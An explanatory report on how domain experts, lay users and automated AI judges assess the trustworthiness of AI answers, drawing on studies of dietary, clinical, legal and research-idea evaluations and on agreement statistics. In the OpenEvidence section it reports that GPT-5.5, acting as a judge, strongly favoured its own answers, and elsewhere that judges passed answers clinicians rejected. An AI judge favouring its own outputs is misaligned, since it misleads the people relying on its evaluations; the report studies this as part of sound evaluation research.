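# Domain Experts, Lay Users and Automated Judges in Assessing Whether AI Outputs Can Be Trusted

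## What does it mean to assess whether an AI output can be trusted?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are programs trained on enormous amounts of text that can answer questions and follow written instructions. Their answers usually read well whether or not they are right, so anyone who wants to give them to patients, students or customers needs a way to judge them. A short program can mark a sum or a multiple-choice answer, but not a page of medical advice. Good advice has no single correct wording, so a person or another machine has to read it.

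Three kinds of evaluator make most assessments of whether an AI output can be trusted. A domain expert, such as a dietitian judging dietary advice, has professional training in the subject of the output. A lay user lacks that training and is often one of the people who will use the system. An automated judge is a language model that a developer prompts to score, compare or check an AI system's outputs, a method researchers call LLM-as-a-judge.

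### One answer, three evaluators

In May 2024 a team of gastroenterologists in Shanghai asked GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, thirty common patient questions about inflammatory bowel disease, the group of chronic gut disorders that includes Crohn's disease. One question was which foods to avoid. *Revolutionizing inflammatory bowel disease healthcare communication* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's answer ruled out all high-fibre foods and all dairy products, saying they might make symptoms worse. Five board-certified gastroenterologists, who did not know which answers came from a machine, scored the answers out of 5, and this was one of only two of the model's thirty answers to average 3 or less.

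The advice sounds reasonable, but a dietitian can tell that it is wrong for most readers and only partly right for a few. Current guidelines recommend a Mediterranean diet, with plenty of fresh fruit and vegetables, to patients who have no specific reason to avoid it. The review *Dietary Strategies for Gut Barrier Integrity in Inflammatory Bowel Disease* singles out people with symptomatic strictures (narrowed stretches of bowel), who may need to limit insoluble fibre. Even for patients with strictures, according to *Dietary Interventions and Oral Nutritional Supplementation in Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, the European nutrition society ESPEN now recommends cooking, blending or pureeing fibrous foods rather than cutting out fibre completely. A dietitian who knows this can ask whether the patient has a stricture.

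A patient can check other things, such as whether she understood the answer, whether she could live on the diet it describes, and perhaps whether yoghurt has ever troubled her. She can't tell from her own experience whether a rule for all patients is sound. He and colleagues also had ten patients score the answers on a scale that combined ease of understanding with helpfulness. GPT-4o's ten answers on daily management, including the one about food, averaged 4.28 out of 5. That average doesn't show how the patients rated this particular answer, and the scale didn't measure whether the advice was correct.

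The Shanghai study did not use an automated judge. If it had, the judge would have received the question and answer as text. It could have checked whether the answer addressed the question, whether it contradicted itself, and whether it agreed with the judge model's training or any guideline the researchers had pasted in. But the judge might have learned the same outdated advice as the model it was judging. Language models do repeat such advice. *Examining the Accuracy and Reproducibility of Responses to Nutrition Questions* (Samaan, Issokson and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer in which GPT-4 recommended a low-residue diet, which people often equate with low fibre, although international guidance is that these patients should eat more fibre.

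Asking each kind of evaluator what a good answer should contain shows the difference more directly. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) did this with a question from a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease who has frequent flare-ups and wants to know what to eat and avoid. One dietitian required a rule for fluid intake of one ounce for every two pounds of body weight. One lay user wanted a basic explanation of the disease and its impact. A language model required clear, actionable dietary advice tailored to a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease, which restates the question as a requirement. The researchers chose these single examples for display and deliberately gave the model a minimal prompt, so the examples illustrate the difference but don't measure it.

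### Trust, trustworthiness and its parts

An output is trusted if people rely on it, and trustworthy if that reliance is warranted. A patient who gives up lentils after reading GPT-4o's answer has trusted it, but her trust is not evidence that she should have. People can also ignore a trustworthy answer because it is dull or badly laid out.

The Shanghai patients are a small example of how wording might change one without the other. On treatment questions, they scored the gastroenterologists' answers above GPT-4o's, 4.54 to 4.21. The patients themselves mentioned brevity and focus, but He and colleagues suspect that words like "possibly" and "approximately" also put them off, while the doctors' firmer language convinced them. If so, this is a little worrying, since "possibly" is sometimes the accurate word. The review *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes more generally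 that users' satisfaction can be a good measure of perceived helpfulness but a bad one of factual accuracy.

"Is it trustworthy?" is too broad a question for a rating form, so evaluators divide it into narrower ones. Most of these concern accuracy, completeness, verifiability, risk of harm or fitness for the user.

Accuracy is mostly a matter of degree. Samaan and colleagues had two dietitians who specialise in bowel disease grade GPT-4's answers to 88 nutrition questions, with a third to settle disagreements. No answer was completely wrong, but 15 (17%) mixed correct statements with incorrect or outdated ones. Eight of those 15 were answers to questions about diet for reducing symptoms and inflammation, a category of only 20 questions. Some errors were easy to miss. Asked whether a plant-based diet cures the disease, GPT-4 replied that such a diet is "not a guaranteed cure", which implies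 that it sometimes is one.

An answer can also contain nothing false and still leave out what matters. Another 12 of the 88 were correct but inadequate, meaning that a dietitian would have had something important to add. He and colleagues defined completeness differently, reserving the top score for answers that went beyond expectations with extra information or context. GPT-4o beat the gastroenterologists on that definition, 4.42 to 4.19. This result deserves caution, because a scale that rewards extra material tends to favour whoever writes more.

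Verifiability is whether the reader can trace a claim to a source and check it. A statement without a source may be accurate but give a patient no way to confirm it, and He and colleagues criticize GPT-4o's answers for this. When a system does cite sources, the rater must also open each one and check whether it supports the sentence it accompanies.

Risk of harm depends on how bad the consequences of an error would be and how likely someone is to act on it. Neither of these two medical studies scored it separately, so differences in harm can be lost. The other low-scoring answer in the Shanghai study concerned how often to have a colonoscopy. The model suggested yearly examinations during active disease, whereas international recommendations are for one every six to nine months in active Crohn's disease and sooner in active ulcerative colitis. Missing a needed examination is a different sort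 of harm from needlessly giving up cheese, but both errors score 3 or below on a five-point accuracy scale.

Fitness for the user is how well an answer suits the reader's condition, circumstances and vocabulary. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) assessed this with separate questions, asking dietitians which of two responses was better tailored to the individual and which would be easier for someone of average health literacy to follow. Samaan and colleagues, by contrast, reworded personal questions into general ones before putting them to GPT-4, which made the answers easier to grade but left fitness for the user mostly untested.

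### How an automated judge works, and the three common formats

An automated judge is usually an ordinary language model with a carefully written prompt. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists its inputs as the item to evaluate, the criteria, the type of evaluation (one item at a time, a pair or a longer list) and, optionally, a reference answer. The judge returns a result such as a score or a label, and sometimes an explanation or suggestions for improvement.

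The best-known prompts come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The prompt for comparing two answers opens with an instruction to act as an impartial judge. It lists six criteria (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail) and includes warnings against favouring an answer for its position or length. The user's question and the two answers follow. The model must write a short explanation and finish with a code for the first answer, the second or a tie, which a script extracts and counts. In a second version of the prompt, the model scores a single answer from 1 to 10.

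This prompt doesn't define accuracy for Crohn's disease or any other topic. The judge has to rely on its training for that, unless the developer provides the information, for instance in a reference answer. A language model generates each word from the words before it, so an explanation can shape the verdict only if it comes first. In the comparison of dietetics answers, Szymanski and colleagues collected the verdict first and then asked for two or three sentences of justification. Those sentences may be useful to read, but they can't have contributed to the verdict.

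People and models use much the same rating formats. In a scale rating, the evaluator gives each output a number, often from 1 to 5. This is quick and produces averages that are easy to compare. But raters interpret the numbers differently, and the step from 2 to 3 need not mean the same as the step from 4 to 5. Averages can also hide poor answers. In Shanghai, GPT-4o's mean accuracy was 4.50 and the gastroenterologists' was 4.53, but these similar averages obscure the two lowest-rated answers.

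In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator says which of two outputs is better. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends this format when raters struggle to apply an absolute scale consistently. Comparing *n* systems takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairings, so six systems need 15 and twenty need 190. The verdict is also only relative, so one answer is rated better even if both wrongly ban fibre.

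A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an output. For the Crohn's question, the criteria might be that the answer avoids telling every patient to cut out fibre and that it mentions strictures. Evaluators usually agree more when they apply narrow criteria like these than when they give an overall impression. A rubric also records some of the specialist's knowledge in a form that a lay user or an automated judge can apply, but it covers only the mistakes its author thought of.

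### Reliability, validity and ecological validity

Ratings in any format can be unreliable or invalid. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent judgments of the same output agree. Validity is how well a judgment measures what its designers want it to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues link poor reliability to random error, which scatters judgments in all directions, and poor validity to systematic error, which pushes them all the same way.

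Collecting more ratings averages out random error but doesn't remove a bias that all the raters share. For example, a judge that always picked the longer of two answers would give the same verdict every time it compared the same pair, so it would be perfectly reliable but nearly useless as a measure of accuracy.

The reliability of raters is also different from the consistency of the system they rate, though the two are easily confused. Samaan and colleagues put every question to GPT-4 twice, and for 81 of the 88 questions, the two answers were either both graded error-free or both graded as containing errors. This result describes GPT-4's consistency, but it doesn't establish how often two dietitians would agree on the grade for the same answer.

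Ecological validity is how closely the conditions of an evaluation match those of real use. The two medical studies compromised on it in different ways. Samaan et al. took questions from clinic visits, Facebook groups and Reddit and entered them without extra prompting, as a patient might, but reworded some of them first. He et al. gave patients a fixed list of questions and answers in a uniform format, so that nobody could guess which answers were machine-generated. The blinding was sensible, but it meant that patients rated something a little different from what ChatGPT's users see and could not ask follow-up questions.

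### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of reliability is percent agreement, the share of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe". It can mislead badly when one verdict is much more common than the other.

| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: safe | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Rater A: unsafe | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

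They agree on 92 outputs, so percent agreement is 92%. But each of them calls 94% of the outputs safe. Two people labeling at random at that rate would both say "safe" in 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of cases and both say "unsafe" in 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36%, so they would agree 88.72% of the time.

Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Here kappa is (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It is low because both raters flagged only 2 of the 10 outputs that at least one of them flagged as unsafe. The raters therefore agree little about which outputs are unsafe, which is a problem if the assessment is meant to catch unsafe advice.

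Had the same raters agreed on 46 safe outputs and 46 unsafe ones, and split the other 8 evenly, percent agreement would still be 92% but kappa would be 0.84. Kappa therefore depends on how common each verdict is as well as on how well the raters understand each other, and a low value where unsafe outputs are rare is no proof of careless rating. It makes sense to report both numbers along with the table. (Other coefficients exist for larger groups of raters and for ordered scales.)

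### How automated judging became standard

Percent agreement established the reputation of automated judges. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, with ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. In one, the model had to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. Six models answered the questions. Both GPT-4 and a group of 58 people compared the answers in pairs, and the people cast about 3,000 votes.

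On the opening questions, with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Random guessing would give 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them. Using those baselines in the kappa formula gives roughly 0.70 for GPT-4 and 0.62 for the humans without ties, and 0.49 and 0.45 with them. (Cohen's kappa itself would estimate chance agreement from how often each rater gave each verdict.) The headline result therefore depends on excluding ties, which removed more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people.

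The paper's appendix explains why these results don't show that GPT-4 was a better judge than a person. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so human agreement is 1/3. A judge that votes A scores 2/3 just by siding with the majority. Agreement also depended on how hard the choice was, rising from about 70% when the two models were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was far better. The six models ranged from GPT-4 down to a small model with no training as a chat assistant.

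The same team compared GPT-4's judgments with 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where ordinary users ask their own questions and compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the votes 87% of the time, so its match with everyday preferences extended beyond the 80 questions.

The 58 were mostly graduate students, came from more than ten universities and earned about $35 an hour. Zheng and colleagues count them as experts because they were more skilled than typical crowd workers, which is a lower bar than professional training in the subject of each answer. They could skip up to five questions when unsure, and for some mathematics and reasoning questions they could look at a reference solution. None of the eight categories was medical or legal advice, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they largely neglected safety and combined accuracy,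 relevance and creativity into a single verdict.

On the tasks tested, the result was strong. The automated judge was cheap and fast, and it agreed with people about as often as another person did. Thousands of papers on the method have followed. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the early studies validated automated judges mainly by their correlation with human ratings, a test that is only as good as the ratings themselves. Graduate students' comparisons of travel blogs and algebra answers could not show how well automated judges would assess answers to a dietitian's questions, and later work has found that these judges can disagree with experts.

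## Do automated judges reach the same verdicts as domain experts?

### Dietitians, psychologists and GPT-4

In 2024 Szymanski and colleagues ran a comparison much like the one behind MT-Bench, but with professionals instead of graduate students. They recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists and prepared 25 questions for each field, on subjects such as food allergies, diets for particular diseases, anxiety and bipolar disorder. GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5-turbo answered every question. The experts and the automated judge, GPT-4, separately chose the better answer in each pair.

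GPT-4's overall preference matched the dietitians' 64% of the time and the psychologists' 60%, rising to 68% and 64% when it was prompted to act as an expert in the field. The experts agreed with one another more often, 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health. When ten lay users per field judged the same pairs, GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 learned lay people's preferences in training, since developers mostly use lay raters when they train models on human feedback.

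That may be right, but 25 questions are too few for a firm conclusion. Each question moves the agreement rate by four points, so 64% is 16 questions, 60% is 15, and the expert prompt gained one question in each field. A 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 25 runs from about 45% to 80%. The gap between lay users and experts is four questions in dietetics and five in mental health, and a chi-squared test on those counts gives p-values of roughly 0.2 and 0.1, which is weak evidence of any difference. Szymanski and colleagues report p < 0.0001, but they may have treated the 250 votes in each group (ten people, 25 questions) as independent, which votes on the same 25 pairs are not.

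The results for each category rest on even fewer verdicts. Each question came with two narrower ones, on aspects such as accuracy and clarity, which makes 50 verdicts across five categories, or about ten in each. The expert prompt cut GPT-4's agreement with the psychologists on clarity from 70% to 40%, which was probably a difference of three verdicts.

The written explanations are more informative than these percentages. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it used a couple of vague symptoms to tell the reader what condition they likely had. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer.

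Other judges of that generation had similar trouble. *Savaal* (2025), which presents a quiz-writing system, used GPT-4o to rate 420 questions that experts had already reviewed. GPT-4o rarely gave a negative rating for how well a question tested understanding, and automatically tuning the prompt did not improve its correlation with the experts.

### Agreement between experts as a benchmark

No judge can agree with every expert if the experts disagree among themselves. Researchers therefore usually compare a judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. This comparison makes sense only if both figures measure the same thing, which they often don't.

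Take GPT-4's 64% and the dietitians' 75%. All the judge's agreement rates on overall preference are multiples of four, which suggests that Szymanski and colleagues combined the ten votes on each question into a single verdict before comparing. A combined verdict is easier to match than one person's opinion. Suppose, as a simplification, that each dietitian independently sides with the prevailing view with probability *q*. Two dietitians agree when both side with it or both depart from it:

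agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

Setting this to 0.75 gives a *q* of about 0.85, so a judge as good as a typical dietitian should match the combined verdict about 85% of the time, rather than 75%. The same calculation for the psychologists gives 83%. GPT-4 fell more than 20 points short of both figures, a gap that is hard to explain by chance even with only 25 questions. If the votes were combined in this way, the study's evidence that GPT-4 disagreed with experts is much stronger than its evidence that GPT-4 agreed better with lay users.

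Loose definitions of agreement can also make a judge seem closer to experts than it is. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which covers a system that writes reports of rare diseases, compares an automated judge with clinicians on 30 assessments and counts two scores as agreeing if they are no more than two points apart. On whether the reports contained invented facts, agreement was 100% because the judge and the clinicians passed all 30. Kappa is undefined in that case. Because no report in the sample failed, the comparison could not test whether the judge would catch one that should.

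### Physicians and real clinical questions

The largest comparison with matched specialists, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, June 2026), used questions that American physicians had typed into OpenEvidence, a commercial service that answers clinical questions. One question was whether oral fluconazole is contraindicated in pregnancy, and what to use instead. OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8) answered the questions.

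Then 149 practising physicians compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which system had written which. Each physician received questions from their own specialty. They made 1,156 comparisons on 620 questions in 30 specialties. They rated each pair on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, using a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Two thirds of the physicians saw only the text of the answers, and the rest also saw the citations.

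The physicians preferred OpenEvidence on all five criteria. Feng and colleagues report the result as a win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, the win difference was +24.7 for OpenEvidence, −1.5 for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 came last on every criterion.

All three general-purpose models also served as judges. Each received the same pairs in random order, with a prompt to act as an expert US physician and rate the same five criteria. Feng and colleagues say that the judges generally agreed with the physicians about the best system but differed on the other ranks. Their measure of this is Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings by looking at every pair of systems and checking whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. Four systems make six pairs, so:

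tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly opposite ones, and it averages 0 for random ones. Averaged over the five criteria, tau was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. It was −0.07 for the three judges pooled.

These averages can be converted to counts of system pairs. There are 30 pairs, six for each of the five criteria. Assuming no ties, Gemini put 8 of them in the opposite order to the physicians, Claude 11, GPT-5.5 18 and the pooled judges 16. Random rankings would reverse 15 on average, so the pooled judges matched the physicians' order no better than chance, and less well than Gemini or Claude did alone.

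The counts also qualify the claim about the best system. If two rankings have the same winner, only the three pairs among the other systems can be reversed, so tau can't fall below 0. The negative averages therefore mean that GPT-5.5 and the pooled judges each ranked a system other than OpenEvidence first on at least one criterion. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility. If GPT-5.5 ranked itself first where the experts ranked it last, three of the six pairs would be reversed and tau would drop to 0, even if it ranked the other systems in the same order as the experts.

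Still, a ranking of four systems shows very little. Swapping two adjacent systems lowers tau from 1 to 0.67. Nine of the 24 possible orders score 0.33 or more, so a random ranking would score at least 0.33 more than a third of the time. Using five criteria helps less than it might seem, because the same people rated the same pairs on all of them. The physicians' own ranking is also uncertain in the middle. Their accuracy scores for Claude and Gemini were within a point of each other, with margins of error of about eight points, so a judge that reversed the two would lose a third of a point of tau over what was practically a tie.

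Tau also doesn't show whether a judge disagrees with a physician more than another physician would. Two physicians who rated the same pair came within one step of each other 74% to 77% of the time. That is a loose standard on a five-step scale, because it counts "about equal" and "A is somewhat better" as agreement. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the criteria. For verifiability it was only 0.09, perhaps because most of the physicians had no citations to look at. Feng and colleagues call the higher values moderate to high, but by common rules of thumb they are fair at best. Comparing the judges with individual physicians, pair by pair, would be more informative than the rankings, and it could be done with the published ratings.

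The judges might also have done better under other conditions. Feng and colleagues ran them with minimal reasoning and gave them no examples of physicians' ratings.

### Who answered the survey, and who ran it

OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 214 responded and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. Physicians who volunteer to compare AI answers may value different qualities in those answers than their colleagues do. The median time per comparison was about two minutes, which is short for reading two detailed answers and rating them on five criteria.

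OpenEvidence, whose product won, helped design the data collection, carried it out and paid the respondents, and the questions came from its own users. But none of the study's authors is affiliated with the company, they fixed the analysis plan in advance, and the statistician did not know which system was which. Physicians who had never held an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers on accuracy, by 22.6 points compared with 33.8 among its users. On questions from HealthBench, a public test set built by OpenAI, the margin was 14.1 points. The company's role matters more for which product won than for whether the automated judges matched the physicians, since both read the same answers.

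*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, June 2026) reached the opposite conclusion, finding that general-purpose systems beat specialized ones, including OpenEvidence, on several clinical dimensions. Feng and colleagues point to several differences that might explain the conflicting results. The questions in that study came from a hospital-style enterprise version of ChatGPT instead of OpenEvidence. Its 12 graders all worked at one institution and, as far as is known, were not matched to questions by specialty. They scored each answer separately on a four-point scale with a fixed rubric. Feng and colleagues could not test which difference mattered because the study's questions were not public.

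Each kind of system won on questions typed by its own users. That could be a coincidence, but it suggests that physicians' preferences vary. An automated judge that agrees with one of these groups of physicians could therefore disagree with the other.

### The same judge can be strict on one task and lenient on another

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, compared automated judges with individual physicians, which rankings do not do. They gathered physicians' scores for answers to five kinds of medical case, some written by clinicians and others by AI models. Then they gave the answers and the published scoring rubrics to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5. For each task, the table compares the best of the three judges with the agreement between physicians.

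| Task | Agreement between physicians | Best judge's agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about teaching cases (NEJM Healer) | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Real emergency-department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases, 19-point rubric | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Published hospital case conferences | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Decisions about managing patients | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

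On three of the five tasks, an off-the-shelf judge agreed with physicians at least as often as physicians agreed with each other. But the best judge changed from task to task, and a developer choosing one beforehand would not know which to pick. On the landmark cases, Gemini reached 68%, GPT-5 30% and Claude 28%.

A judge's strictness on one set of cases is also a poor guide to its strictness on another. Claude gave the lowest scores of the three judges on the case conferences, averaging 71% where the physicians averaged 88%. On the emergency cases it gave the highest, averaging 82% against the physicians' 78%. Buckley and colleagues narrowed these gaps by training a smaller model on a few cases that physicians had scored.

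When safety is at stake, it is more worrying for a judge to be too lenient than too strict. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians and four automated judges decided whether each of 50 answers was appropriate. GPT-5.5 passed 16 answers that the stricter clinician had rejected and rejected one that the clinician had passed. The corresponding counts were 16 and 3 for Claude Opus, 12 and 3 for Gemini, and 10 and 4 for Grok. Using the stricter clinician as the reference makes any judge look more lenient, but the imbalance is large.

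### A law examination with two sets of marks

The biggest gap in scores comes from a study of the examination for lawyers who want to join Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. Part of the examination is writing a judgment on an invented case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models write that judgment under examination conditions. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both marked the results, and GPT-4o was given the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

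| | GPT-4.1: committee / GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet: committee / GPT-4o | Bielik 2.6: committee / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal provisions (of 30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (of 30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Language and style (of 10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (of 100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so the committee failed all three, while GPT-4o passed them comfortably. The committee found that the models had misapplied provisions and cited articles of law that don't exist. It said the work of Bielik, a small Polish model, deserved disqualification, but GPT-4o put Bielik only five points behind the best paper.

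The committee and the automated judges gave nearly identical marks for the language of the two larger models. The committee agreed that GPT-4.1 in particular wrote like a professional. Its members admitted that the judgments had looked sound to them too at first glance, but they changed their minds when they checked the law.

This evidence comes from one case with three texts. GPT-4o was already more than a year old when the models took the examination. The committee gave a single set of marks, so we can't tell how much two examiners would have differed. The examiners also seem to have known that machines had written the papers, which may have made them stricter. But these limitations don't easily explain a difference of 28 points out of 30 on whether the right law was applied, especially since the automated judge had been given the correct analysis.

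### When judges are nearly unanimous and experts are not

GPT-4o is an old model, but *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* describes a disagreement with much newer judges. The researchers had an AI system analyse collections totalling 758 documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. One version of the system analysed them in a single step. The other followed a series of prompts to identify hidden assumptions, look for what was absent, find patterns and challenge its own conclusions.

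Claude Opus 4.6 judges scored the structured version 15.6% to 32.0% higher, depending on the field. Judges based on GPT-5.2 and the open-weight model GLM-5 also scored it higher, by somewhat smaller margins. To check whether the scoring criteria caused the gap, the researchers removed them and asked only which analysis was better. The judges chose the structured one 96.2% of the time.

Four domain experts then read the analyses without knowing which was which. Two preferred the simple version for its concreteness and factual discipline, one preferred the structured version for its deeper inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference. The automated judges had praised the structured version most for making assumptions explicit, but the two experts who preferred the simple version considered those assumptions common knowledge in the field.

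Four people can't establish what experts in three fields think. They can make it unlikely that experts share a preference of 96%, because four people drawn from such a population would hardly ever split like this. A comparison of short stories shows a similar gulf. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a group of AI judges preferred the stories of a model that reasons before writing 98.3% of the time, while human readers preferred them 58.0% of the time. (Three of the five judges were versions of the same model, so their agreement with each other counts for less than it seems.)

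### Close agreement on research papers and research ideas

Some recent results are much better for automated judges. Researchers at the University of the Witwatersrand tested whether AI could appraise the evidence that a virus causes a cancer, using 24 papers on a suspected link between breast cancer and a virus resembling one that causes mammary tumours in mice. Three specialists from a panel of seven answered questions about each paper's relevance, reliability and strength of evidence, and four models completed the same questionnaire. People wrote the papers, so the study did not test the judging of AI outputs, but reading and grading a technical text is much the same task.

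*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tests each model by adding its answers to those of three experts. If average agreement in the group falls, the model is an outlier. GPT-5 and the much cheaper GPT-5 Nano left agreement unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered it, mainly because their assessments were too generous. One paper they assessed only correlated changes in mouse populations with breast cancer rates, yet one Gemini model judged that it met eight of the ten criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer, and the other judged that it met all ten.

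The test is somewhat forgiving. When the model joins the three experts, three of the six possible pairs of raters still consist only of experts, which dilutes any disagreement by the model. How well the experts agreed with each other also depends on the measure. At least two of the three gave the same answer to 92% of the multiple-choice questions, but Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among raters and corrects for chance, was only 0.34. The researchers judged alpha unsuitable for so few raters and designed their own measures. They also used GPT-5 to score how much the longer written answers overlapped.

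GPT-5 agreed with the experts on overall ratings, but it missed most of the known contradictions when it read full papers. A human reader had found 13, such as figures that didn't match between sections. GPT-5 found one of these when given the full papers and 12 when given only the relevant passages. It also found five genuine contradictions that the human reader had missed. A judge can evidently give a paper about the same score as an expert without noticing the same faults.

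*InsightPro* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra, the newest judge in any of these comparisons, with three experts. The experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas on six qualities, including novelty, importance and soundness, without knowing which system had produced them. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's correlated with theirs at 0.59. Soundness was the only quality on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other, and it is the closest of the six to whether an idea can be trusted.

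### What separates high agreement from low

How well an automated judge agrees with experts depends partly on the strength of the model. In *InsightPro*, correlation with the experts rose steadily with model ability, from 0.43 for the small open-weight Qwen3.8-27B to 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra. *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, by Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues, likewise found that larger models judged daily reports from drilling rigs more consistently, while smaller ones lost track of numbers and technical terms, though the wording of the prompt and the method of combining scores still made a large difference. Several of the older failures, including the Polish one, might well shrink with a stronger, current model.

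A judge's strength can't explain why it does well and badly in the same study, though. The Polish marks suggest that a judge does better when it can easily find what it needs in the text it is given. GPT-4o's marks for the two larger models' language, which anyone can assess from the text, were close to the committee's, but its marks for legal accuracy, which requires knowing the law and checking each citation, were far off. Contradictions in research papers were easy for GPT-5 when the relevant passages were side by side and hard when they were scattered through a long document. Summaries of medical records are also a favourable case, because everything a summary should contain is in the record. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Croxford and colleagues that found high agreement on that task, and contrasts it with one by Shi and colleagues in which the ratings of more than 400 physicians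 on real cases differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators.

Agreement also depends on how much the outputs differ in quality. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 matched people best when one model was far better than the other. Similarly, the judges in the OpenEvidence study were better at identifying the winner than at ranking the rest. An automated judge may therefore be able to rule out a poor system but not to choose between two decent ones.

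Low agreement between automated judges and experts sometimes reflects disagreement among the experts themselves. Salinas (2026) points out that in law, history and philosophy, two opposing answers can both be of high quality if each is well argued by the standards of the discipline. Experts will then disagree for good reasons, and no judge can match them all. In *InsightPro*, soundness was the hardest quality to agree on, both for the experts and for every judge.

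A single agreement figure can hide differences between criteria. *AI Consilium* cites Williams and colleagues, who compared five judges with clinicians on eleven criteria and found that even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of them. Pooling the judges helped only a little. A judge that agrees with physicians about whether an answer is complete may disagree with them about whether the treatment is appropriate or safe, so each criterion needs its own comparison with experts.

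## What do lay users notice, and what do they miss?

### The criteria that people and models write

People with different training choose different criteria for an evaluation. The contrasting requirements for the Crohn's question came from a study by Szymanski and colleagues of five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users who had once had help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each person worked on three tasks in one field. They wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, then revised or added to them after reading three AI-generated answers. The researchers also put five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, through the same two phases.

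In one task about breakfast cereal, a dietitian wanted the answer to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily value for added sugar and at least 10% each for fibre and protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. GPT-4o's criterion required a detailed assessment of the added sugars and their potential impact. Only the dietitian's criterion could rule out an answer for recommending the wrong cereal, and a detailed but mistaken assessment would still meet GPT-4o's.

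The mathematics tasks produced a similar split. For a pupil who had made an error solving an equation, one teacher wanted the answer to name the likely mistake, which was dividing instead of subtracting. A lay user wanted the answer to tell the pupil whether anything was wrong and then ask questions to re-teach the method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed appropriate notation and step-by-step calculations as requirements.

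Lay users also asked for plain language, affordable food, headings and bullet points. The table gives the average number of nutrition criteria per person or model on four subjects, before and after seeing the answers.

| Subject of the criterion | Dietitians: before / after | Lay users: before / after | Models: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of a diet | 1.2 / 2.0 | 0 / 0 | 1.2 / 0.2 |
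| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6 / 0.6 | 0 / 0.4 | 0 / 0 |
| Being understandable | 0 / 4.2 | 0.6 / 1.8 | 1.2 / 0.4 |
| Visual formatting | 0 / 1.4 | 1.8 / 1.6 | 0.4 / 0.2 |

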